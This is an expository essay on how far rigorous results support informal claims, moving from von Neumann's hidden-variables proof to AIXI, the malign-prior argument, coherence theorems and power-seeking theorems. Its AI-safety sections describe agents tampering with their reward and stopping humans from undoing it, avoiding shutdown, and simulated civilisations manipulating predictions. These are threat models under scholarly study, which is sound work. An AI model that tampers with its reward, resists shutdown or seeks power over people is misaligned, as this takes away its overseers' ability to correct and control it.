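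Physicists disagree about what to rely on in such a situation. In a comment on Distler's *The Role of Rigour* (2006), the mathematician Greg Kuperberg argued that without experiments "rigor is all that you have", though it can fall short of a complete proof, as when two independent calculations agree. Jacques Distler, a string theorist, replied that even a theorem does not help if its assumptions are physically wrong. His example was a uniqueness theorem in loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory. Some supporters of loop quantum gravity took the theorem to mean that any quantum theory of gravity of a certain kind must use one particular mathematical construction. Distler objected that the theorem assumes much more symmetry than physicists normally require, and that the same construction seems to give wrong results for familiar systems where the right answers are known.

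### Von Neumann's proof about hidden variables

The most famous theorem to face this objection is in von Neumann's 1932 book, where he also rejected the delta function for its lack of rigour. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different results. *Hidden variables* would be further facts about a particle that determine each result in advance, much as the exact motion of a tossed coin determines whether it lands heads. For decades, many physicists believed that von Neumann had proved such variables impossible.

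His proof assumes that averages add. If A and B are any two measurable quantities, then

average of (A + B) = average of A + average of B,

even if nobody can measure A and B together. This is true of every state in quantum mechanics, and von Neumann assumed it for hidden-variable states too. It follows, with some weaker assumptions, that the averages of yes-or-no quantities (1 for yes, 0 for no) must vary continuously as one passes from one such quantity to another. But if hidden variables determine every result, each of these averages is exactly 0 or exactly 1. A continuous quantity cannot jump from 0 to 1, so the answers must be all yes or all no. Neither is possible, because in a complete set of mutually exclusive alternatives exactly one answer is yes.

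John Bell showed what is wrong with the assumption in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966), using the spin of an electron. In suitable units, measuring the spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let A be the spin along one direction and B the spin along a direction at right angles to it. Then A + B is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring it gives +√2 or −√2. If hidden variables fix A and B at ±1 each, the two values add up to −2, 0 or 2, so their sum cannot equal the value of A + B for an individual electron.

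But there is no reason why they should. To measure A + B, an experimenter turns the magnet to the diagonal direction, which is a different experiment from measuring A and B and adding the results. Quantum mechanics requires only that the averages over many electrons add, and they can do so even though the individual values do not. For electrons prepared so that A is always +1, the predictions are:

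| Quantity | Possible results | Chance of the positive result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, −1 | 100% | 1 |
| B | +1, −1 | 50% | 0 |
| A + B | +√2, −√2 | about 85% | 1 |

Bell also constructed hidden variables that reproduce all the predictions for a single spin. A simpler model does the same. In this model, each electron carries a hidden arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction. The combined arrow is the sum of this arrow and another of length 1 pointing in the direction in which the experimenter prepared the spin. The spin along any chosen direction is +1 if the combined arrow is less than 90° from that direction, and −1 otherwise. The component of a random arrow along a fixed direction is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the chance of getting +1 is (1 + c)/2, as quantum mechanics predicts, where c is the cosine of the angle between the prepared direction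 and the measured one. For the diagonal, c is about 0.707 and the chance is about 85%, as in the table. In 1952 David Bohm had already published a hidden-variable theory that reproduces the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics for particles in general.

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, had criticised the same assumption in a 1935 essay. She accepted that averages add for quantities that one can measure together. For other quantities, she argued, the rule needs a justification, and the only one available comes from the quantum formula for averages, which describes a collection of particles with the same wave function. The question is whether some further property divides such a collection into smaller groups with definite results. Assuming that the rule holds within each group means assuming that no such property exists. Her essay had little influence, and the objection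 became widely known only through Bell.

Some philosophers of physics think that Hermann and Bell misread the theorem. Jeffrey Bub, in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), argues that von Neumann did not mean to exclude every kind of hidden variable. On Bub's reading, he proved that the probabilities of quantum mechanics cannot come from ignorance of values that the measured quantities already had. Bohm's theory is consistent with this, because in that theory the result of a spin measurement depends partly on the apparatus and does not reveal a value that existed beforehand. Dennis Dieks argues similarly in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2017) that von Neumann claimed only that a hidden-variable theory must have a very different structure from quantum mechanics. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack disagree, and maintain in *Homer Nodded* (2018) that the argument has the gap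 that Hermann and Bell identified.

Von Neumann's own wording is ambiguous. He wrote that for hidden variables to be possible, "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false". This could mean that the structure of the theory would have to change, as Bub and Dieks think, or that its predictions would have to be wrong. Bohm's theory shows that the second claim is false. On either reading the derivation is valid, and the common belief that it ruled out all hidden variables was mistaken.

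The derivation is valid, so checking its steps, even by machine, could not have exposed the problem. The assumption also looked harmless because it holds for every state that quantum mechanics describes. Hermann found the weakness by asking what the assumption meant for the hypothetical states the proof was about. Bell's example with two spin directions needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

Bell and, independently, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker then proved a better theorem, which assumes additivity only for quantities that can be measured together. It shows that hidden variables cannot give every measurement a result that is independent of what else the experimenter measures at the same time, except in the simplest systems, such as a single spin.

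## AIXI: an idealised agent and the claims made from it

AIXI, the unbounded agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, combines ideal prediction with ideal planning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still calls the theory "today's best understanding of machine (super) intelligence in the limit".

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every computable one, meaning every rule for producing percepts that a computer program could carry out. In the version that Leike and Hutter (2015) analyse in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the probability of a run of percepts, given a run of actions, is

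ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions).

The sum runs over all environments ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) form the *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Each extra bit halves the weight. After every percept, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it best. It then picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, discounting distant ones.

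Suppose there are only two possible environments. In the first, whose program is 10 bits long, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, whose program is 13 bits long, the left lever also gives 0.5 but the right lever gives 1. The first gets 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Pulling the right lever therefore gives an average immediate reward of only 1/9. But it also reveals which environment AIXI is in, and if it is the second, AIXI can collect 1 at every later step. AIXI explores only when it expects what it learns to increase its total reward, which here, without discounting, requires more than eight remaining steps, including the current one.

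Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute the sum. Computing it would require knowing which programs ever produce the observed percepts, but some run for ever without producing anything, and Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can identify them. Running more programs for longer improves the estimate, but nobody can tell how far off it is. Researchers have made computable versions of AIXI by penalising slow programs, but according to *From AGI to ASI* these remain impractical.

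The prior also depends on the *reference machine*, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that different machines lead to different predictions, so the prior is less objective than its supporters maintain. The choice of machine has a limited effect on pure prediction. If a 100-bit program can translate one language into another, translation adds at most 100 bits to any program, and the bound on wrong predictions about a computable sequence rises by only a fixed amount. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that prediction succeeds in the limit even with a terrible reference machine.

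### Tampering and anvils

AI safety researchers use AIXI as a precise example of a capable agent whose aim can conflict with ours. Its only aim is a high reward, which is just a number it receives with each observation. This leads to the informal claim that AIXI would tamper with its reward. Suppose it has learned that doing its job gives a reward of 0.8 per step, and that rewiring the device that delivers the reward would give 1 per step forever. By definition, it then rewires the device. If people might undo the change, it also stops them whenever doing so raises its expected reward. The argument is sound once AIXI has learned these facts, but whether it would learn them depends on what it explores, which depends on its prior.

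Another informal claim is that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own hardware, because it takes itself to be outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who acts on the game by pressing buttons but does not expect to be part of it. In AIXI's formula, actions do enter each environment from outside, and no environment on the list could generate AIXI's actions, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them.

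AIXI's definition allows for environments that stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter mention that this can be interpreted as the agent dying, although they use the feature mainly as a technical device. It is therefore too strong to say that AIXI cannot represent its own death. AIXI would avoid an action that it expected to end its percepts, because no reward would follow. But it cannot learn the danger from its own experience, because its percepts have continued after every action it has taken. It may see anvils crush other machines, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will conclude that an anvil could crush it, since this too depends on the prior.

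### What AIXI's optimality amounts to

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including doing nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so AIXI's Pareto optimality does little to support treating it as the ideal agent.

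The proof takes any policy and a rival that does better in some environment. The two policies must choose different actions after some shared history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 for ever otherwise. This environment is computable because its program needs to store only a finite history and one action. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate the first policy. Since this holds for any policy, Hutter's theorem was correct but did not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

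Leike and Hutter also showed that a bad reference machine can do lasting harm to an agent. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of its own actions. For any computable policy π, however poor, they constructed a prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected reward is not close to zero.

The construction starts from an ordinary mixture ξ and adds an environment ν. While the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like ξ. After the first departure from π, it pays 0 for ever. The new mixture is

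ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so ξ′ still counts as universal. Let ε be 0.01, and let π be "always pull the left lever" in a world where the left lever pays 0.5 and the right lever pays 1.

- While AIXI pulls the left lever, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights. The probability of ν stays at 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and that of ξ at about 0.0099.
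- Once AIXI has seen the left lever pay 0.5 many times, it expects about 0.5 a step from continuing.
- If it pulls the right lever, ν pays 0 and ξ pays at most 1, so it expects at most 0.0099 a step.

AIXI therefore never pulls the right lever and never discovers that it gives more reward. Leike and Hutter call such a prior *dogmatic*. Requiring that the reference machine can run ordinary programs with little extra code is unlikely to rule it out, because for ε = 0.01 their upper bound on the extra code is only 7 bits. Any such test also needs its own reference machine, which raises the same question.

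Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then earns a third of the possible reward, less than it could earn by tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because it expects almost nothing from obeying when the policy is about to guess wrong. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the test uses AIXI's own reference machine. With a different machine, a dogmatic AIXI can score close to the minimum, and with some machines, doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

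Some positive results still hold. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows. In certain simple environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that plans further and further ahead comes to act optimally. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more than AIXI and, on average over time, approaches the best achievable reward whatever the reference machine. However, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, where rewards are low but the best remaining policy is easy to find. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no nontrivial optimality result left that was independent of the reference machine.

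Their theorem also implies that the claim "AIXI would tamper with its reward" is incomplete until someone specifies the prior and what AIXI has already observed. A dogmatic prior built around a policy that never touches the reward device would keep AIXI from tampering, as long as that policy earned reasonably high reward, while a prior built around a policy of successful tampering would make AIXI tamper.

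### Trying to prove that AIXI fails inside the world

An agent is *embedded* if it is part of the world it acts on. Many researchers assumed that AIXI could not work as an embedded agent, but Wyeth (2025), announcing the paper with Hutter, reported finding no solid formal proof of this.

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct modification, which they call *joint AIXI*. It applies the universal prior to the whole record of actions and percepts, so its hypotheses must explain the agent's actions by the same rules as everything else. The agent's actions are then evidence about which hypothesis is true. Wyeth and Hutter obtained one negative and one positive result.

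The negative result concerns perhaps the simplest environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution assigns to the correct rewards falls to 0 as the sequence grows. This cannot happen with ordinary AIXI's distribution, which includes the true environment with a fixed positive weight. The true environment gives the correct rewards probability 1, so the probability that the whole distribution assigns to them never falls below that weight.

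The positive result requires a small change to the universal prior. The prior's probabilities for the possible next symbols add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. The change is to rescale them to add up to 1, so that 0.6 and 0.2, for example, become 0.75 and 0.25. The probability of the correct next percept then tends to 1 in every computable, deterministic environment that never stops, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

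Wyeth and Hutter's theorems thus only partly support the common view that AIXI fails when embedded. The proof of failure lets an adversary choose the actions, and it uses a sequence that no program could generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. Their theorems also do not settle the claims about anvils and tampering, which concern what the agent does rather than whether its predictions converge.

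### Agents that include themselves in their hypotheses

A different approach is to enlarge AIXI's list of hypotheses until it includes worlds that contain such agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why we cannot just add the missing hypotheses. Suppose two agents each keep a list of ways in which the other might behave. If the second agent's actual behaviour is missing from the first agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the first agent's beliefs, which may change its best behaviour, and the new behaviour may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding it there can then change the second agent's behaviour. The list therefore has to contain the behaviour of the agents who use it from the start.

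Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to build one in 2015. Their *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the device. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above ½, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, with equal chances of yes and no, and the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists mathematically.

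Wyeth and Hutter think a version of AIXI with this oracle resolves the problems in their own paper. An algorithm can approximate this agent, and its answers improve the longer it runs. But the agent is still unbounded, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

Meulemans and colleagues replace AIXI's environments with *universes*, programs that generate the agent's actions and percepts together. They prove that an oracle for the universal prior over these universes can exist, even though the universes may consult it themselves. In any of these universes, an agent's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1. However, an agent may consult the oracle only a limited number of times for each action, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. All agents must also share one prior. With a reflective oracle, agents can have different priors and plan without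 limit, but the oracle assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish.

They also prove that an agent and its surroundings are never independent under this kind of prior. A universe containing two similar agents can have a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, so an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do.

Agents of this type can consider a universe in which an anvil destroys them. But the convergence theorem is about predicting what happens, and an agent still cannot learn from its own destruction. Extra exploration counteracts dogmatic priors, though Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting it to these agents for future work. Putting the agent inside its world removes one idealisation, but the agent still depends on a prior and on an oracle that nobody can build.

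### Could simulated worlds steer the prior?

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that intelligent beings inside some of its programs could manipulate anyone who used it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a very short program can simulate a whole universe. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. Xu estimates that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a method of reading certain cells would take perhaps 16 bytes, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. By comparison, the observations leading up to an important decision might take a million bytes.

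The inhabitants of such a universe could work out that someone elsewhere is making decisions with the universal prior, and that the cells they control affect the prior's predictions. They could simulate the decision-maker's world and output correct predictions for years, then output a false one when a decision came up that they wanted to influence.

One objection is that a program that predicts well and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the program needs no extra code for the cheating, because the inhabitants of the universe it simulates come up with the plan themselves. Another objection is that rival civilisations would cancel one another out. Xu replies that one simple universe might have most of the influence, or that 100 rivals could each act with a probability of 1%.

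In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth identifies a more precise crux. Wyeth had thought that if the universal prior gave the simulation serious weight, we should too, so this was not an attack. Wyeth now thinks the prior is mistaken because it does not account for the fact that anything predicting our universe runs on a computer inside it. A hypothesis must describe the universe and also specify which events in it are the percepts. If the hypothesis involves no simulators, a robot's camera is just one place among many, including the insides of stars, and singling it out takes extra bits. Malign simulators would be interested only in decision-makers, so their hypothesis can omit much of this information.

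As an invented example, suppose the laws of our universe take 1,000 bits to describe and singling out the camera takes another 300, so the honest hypothesis is 1,300 bits long. The malign hypothesis must also describe our laws, but it adds 200 bits for the laws of the simulators' universe and 50 to single out the right simulation. Its total is 1,250 bits, so it gets 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times the weight. If the simulators' laws take 300 bits instead of 200, the honest hypothesis gets 2⁵⁰ times the weight instead. Nobody knows the real figures, and Wyeth finds it unclear which hypothesis gets more weight.

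The guarantee for prediction gives only partial protection. When a program makes a false prediction with certainty, the next observation eliminates it, so the total number of errors is limited. But the guarantee does not control when the errors occur, and one at a crucial moment might be enough to cause serious harm. It also applies only to computable worlds, and a world whose events depend on someone using the exact universal prior is not computable.

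Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes and have a great deal of computing power. They cannot compute the universal prior either, so they would struggle to predict one another. Wyeth concludes that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed" but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the argument. The prior is defined exactly, but the argument depends on how complex certain civilisations are and what they want, which no theorem establishes.

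In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one reader proposed limiting the length and running time of the programs, which preserves a similar guarantee against any competitor within the limits. Another replied that a limit on running time would usually exclude programs that simulate our universe, because they need so much computation. The search might then settle on a program that is a general predictor, possibly with goals of its own.

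The worry may not depend on the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that a more general argument can replace that part of the reasoning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the same concern to trained models that predict what their "cameras", or sources of data, will show. A model that is very uncertain how its cameras work might give weight to the possibility that a hostile future AI is simulating them, and its predictions would then depend on that AI's goals. Whether a real model is vulnerable depends on what it has learned in training about where its data come from, and nobody can work that out from the definition of AIXI.

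## Coherence and power-seeking: informal arguments turned into theorems

AIXI pursues reward because Hutter defined it that way. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would come to act much like maximisers, whatever their design. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on the same ideas, gives the example of a program that can play both chess and checkers and must decide how much weight to give each. A *utility function* settles such questions by giving every outcome a number. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to express their goals as a utility function, then to protect that function from changes, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

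In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the second half of this argument as a general thesis, *instrumental convergence*. Survival and resources, for example, help with so many different goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. An agent that wants to fetch coffee and one that wants to make paperclips will both fail if somebody switches them off. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith set out a six-premise argument for catastrophe in which agents with faulty objectives have reason to seek power over people.

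These arguments were informal, but their supporters have appealed to theorems for the claims that capable agents maximise something and that most maximisers seek power.

### Money pumps and complete preferences

The usual reason for expecting capable agents to maximise a utility function is that agents that don't would waste their resources. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10 cents to swap its drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea. A trader offers it juice, then coffee, then tea, and it accepts each time. It has tea again but 30 cents less. After 100 rounds of what philosophers call a *money pump*, it has lost $30.

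Many writers on AI safety have generalised from such cases. They hold that *coherence theorems* prove that an agent is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have chosen, unless we can describe it as maximising expected utility (the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability). They argue that advanced agents will not make such mistakes, so they will maximise expected utility.

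The best-known theorem in this area is by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities. We can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness:* for any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is exactly indifferent.
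- *Transitivity:* if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence:* if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity:* if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y.

For example, give coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between tea and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, tea has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of coffee or tea is then worth 0.85, so the agent must prefer it to a gamble with an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of water, which is worth 0.8.

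The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that this theorem assumes the four conditions and does not show that agents who violate them will lose money or choose badly. The coherence argument needs a reason to expect advanced agents to meet the conditions. Thornley found the same gap in the other theorems people cite. Some concern only degrees of belief. The *complete class theorem* does connect bad strategies with failing to maximise expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro set out to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern result from "a lack of vulnerabilities" but overlooked completeness.

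Completeness is the disputed premise. Suppose an agent has no preference between its long-lost wedding album and a Fabergé egg. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may still have no preference after the dollar is added, in which case it has a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

There is a money pump for such agents too. The agent holds the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, and then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up a dollar poorer, but it can also refuse. Thornley proposes a policy under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump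 for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices. Such an agent avoids exploitation although no utility function describes its preferences. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but those for the other three assume completeness.

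One commenter replied with a short theorem of the kind Thornley had said did not exist. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can pump money from the agent, its preferences contain no cycles. The commenter acknowledged that assuming such a function exists already assumes completeness. Thornley answered that the theorem only excludes cycles, which is much weaker than proving that an agent maximises expected utility. The commenter agreed that no theorem met Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem but thought the definition odd, because an informal summary of a theorem need not list every assumption. Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* preferred the looser definition used by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, in which a coherence theorem links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency.

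By the end the two main disputants agreed about the mathematics but, as with von Neumann's theorem on hidden variables, still disagreed about what earlier writers had taken the result to show. The commenter also held that coherence theorems alone cannot support an argument for AI risk, because the claim that an AI will have goals needs a separate argument. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the more modest claim that coherence creates pressure towards goals without guaranteeing them.

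Thornley's policy is a counterexample to the claim that agents must have complete preferences to avoid exploitation. It is less clear that agents with incomplete preferences would be safer. In that sequence of trades, an agent that keeps the album behaves just like one that ranked the album first all along. And a complete utility function does not by itself make an agent dangerous, because it can rank outcomes in any order. For example, an agent whose only goal is to be switched off has coherent preferences. An argument from coherence to danger therefore needs a further claim about which utility functions agents are likely to have, or about what most utility functions have in common.

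### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2021) examines what most goals have in common. It uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The agent knows which state it is in, its actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. Future rewards may count for less than immediate ones.

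The video game Pac-Man provides the smallest example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can choose to end the game at a cherry or at an apple. Give the three endings rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
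| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is better in four of the six possible orders of the rewards. If we draw the rewards independently from one continuous distribution, every order is equally likely, so going right is better with probability two-thirds.

The theorem itself does not assume that the rewards are random. It takes any reward function and considers every version obtained by shuffling the rewards among the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, in the paper's sense, if at least as many of these versions strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative, and this holds whichever reward function we start from. Besides an optimal policy and a finite, known environment, the basic result needs two conditions:

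- After relabelling some states by swapping them in pairs, everything the agent can do after going left is also something it can do after going right.
- The agent cannot reach any of these states by making some third move.

The proof uses the swap. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, exchanging the rewards of the swapped states makes right strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the exchange, so at least as many favour right as favour left. In the Pac-Man example, we could swap the ghost with the cherry.

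To connect options with power, Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before. R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which is then averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of ½. If the agent can either stay in a state for ever or move permanently to one other state, the first state has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such rewards. The informal argument had left "power" undefined.

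For any given state, most reward functions do not lead an agent that cares only about its average reward over unlimited time to settle there permanently, if it has other states to choose from. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so Turner and colleagues concluded that these agents tend to avoid it. If an agent can settle in shutdown or in any of 1,000 other states, and all the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the probability that shutdown is best is 1 in 1,001.

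The title of the paper is slightly stronger than its theorems. An action can lead to more power and still be suboptimal under most reward functions, because power is an average over reward functions and a few high values can raise it. Suppose one state is worth 10 under one reward function in ten and 0.4 under the others, while another state is always worth 0.5. The first has the higher average value, 1.36, but the second is worth more under nine reward functions in ten. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner had already softened an early description of the results, saying that one of the links between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological" because both sides depended on the same variable. Writing out the mathematics made it possible to notice this dependence.

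### Agents that do not optimise

Real AI systems seldom act optimally or observe everything. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a version of the theory for nearly optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality altogether in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

The theorem covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if every setting that makes it favour A can be rearranged into one that makes it favour B. If each such setting has n suitable rearrangements, and no two settings share one, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because we can swap the ghost's reward with the cherry's or the apple's.

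Many procedures are retargetable. One chooses among the three endings at random and ignores its setting, so it survives two times in three. Another has a dial numbered from 1 to 6, and sends Pac-Man to the ghost on 1 and to safety on any other number. A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable. The table above also shows that an agent that always picks the *worst* ending goes right in four of the six cases. The result therefore depends on there being more endings on one side, and not on intelligence or even on pursuing a goal.

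The prediction depends on whether the settings assign rewards to first moves or to later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible first moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every move except "down" is fatal. A procedure that assigns rewards to first moves will choose one of the four fatal moves under most settings. A procedure that assigns rewards to later outcomes will choose "down" under most settings, because more outcomes are available to a living player. The same counting argument gives opposite predictions, so anyone who applies it to a real system must know which description fits.

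Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning methods to fit the outcome description more closely. DQN, an older algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of the game, whatever the reward for objects elsewhere, so changing the rewards cannot retarget it. An algorithm that explores a few more rooms can find both a key in the first room and a sword in another. If it stays in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world, though they call this speculation. They also list cases in which their results would give no cause for concern, including systems that have been successfully aligned and systems that cannot be retargeted.

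### From the count to a trained system

We can predict behaviour from a count of reward functions only if we know how likely each function is. Turner and colleagues pointed out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the shuffled versions are not equally likely in practice. They added that it may still be hard to find a version that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli also warn in a footnote that training with a reward changes a network's behaviour but does not ensure that the network will pursue that reward in new situations. A trained system's goals, if it has any, may therefore differ from the reward function in the theorem.

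Thorstad (2026) generalises the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else it can reach at 2 or less will shut down. Most ways of rearranging its values would make it do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad compares this with a person choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it does not make the person more likely to commit one. The number of such rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have had those values instead, which depends on its training.

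Some readers who take the theorems seriously accept much of this. Jannes Elstner, for example, agrees that Turner's results concern a collection of possible agents rather than a particular one, but points to work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them towards individual trained agents.

Thorstad turns to language models for evidence about training. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. He argues that systems with such a broad understanding of human values are unlikely to make the crude mistakes of simple game-playing agents, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. The exchange shows that the model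 could recognise a bad plan when someone described it, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do during a long task when nobody has pointed out that the plan is bad.

Thorstad also shows how easily a modeller can change the count. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep in different ways. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could do the same in the Pac-Man example by dividing the ghost ending into ten, according to the ghost's exact position. Going left would then lead to ten of the twelve endings and be best five times in six.

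Thorstad argues that either people could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states were all much alike and value them similarly. In the second case, we cannot infer much from shutdown being a single state either. A defender could answer that we should shuffle the values of features that agents might care about, rather than those of individual states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their discussion of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on which objects the player holds. If no feature records the ghost's exact position, dividing the ghost ending into more states makes no difference. But the choice of features then needs a justification, which the theorem cannot provide.

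### When more options mean more power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that an AI has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw. Gallow assumes that all outcomes are equally good on average, that each is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and that the values of different outcomes are independent. For any two acts in a one-off decision, each is then as likely as the other to be the better one.

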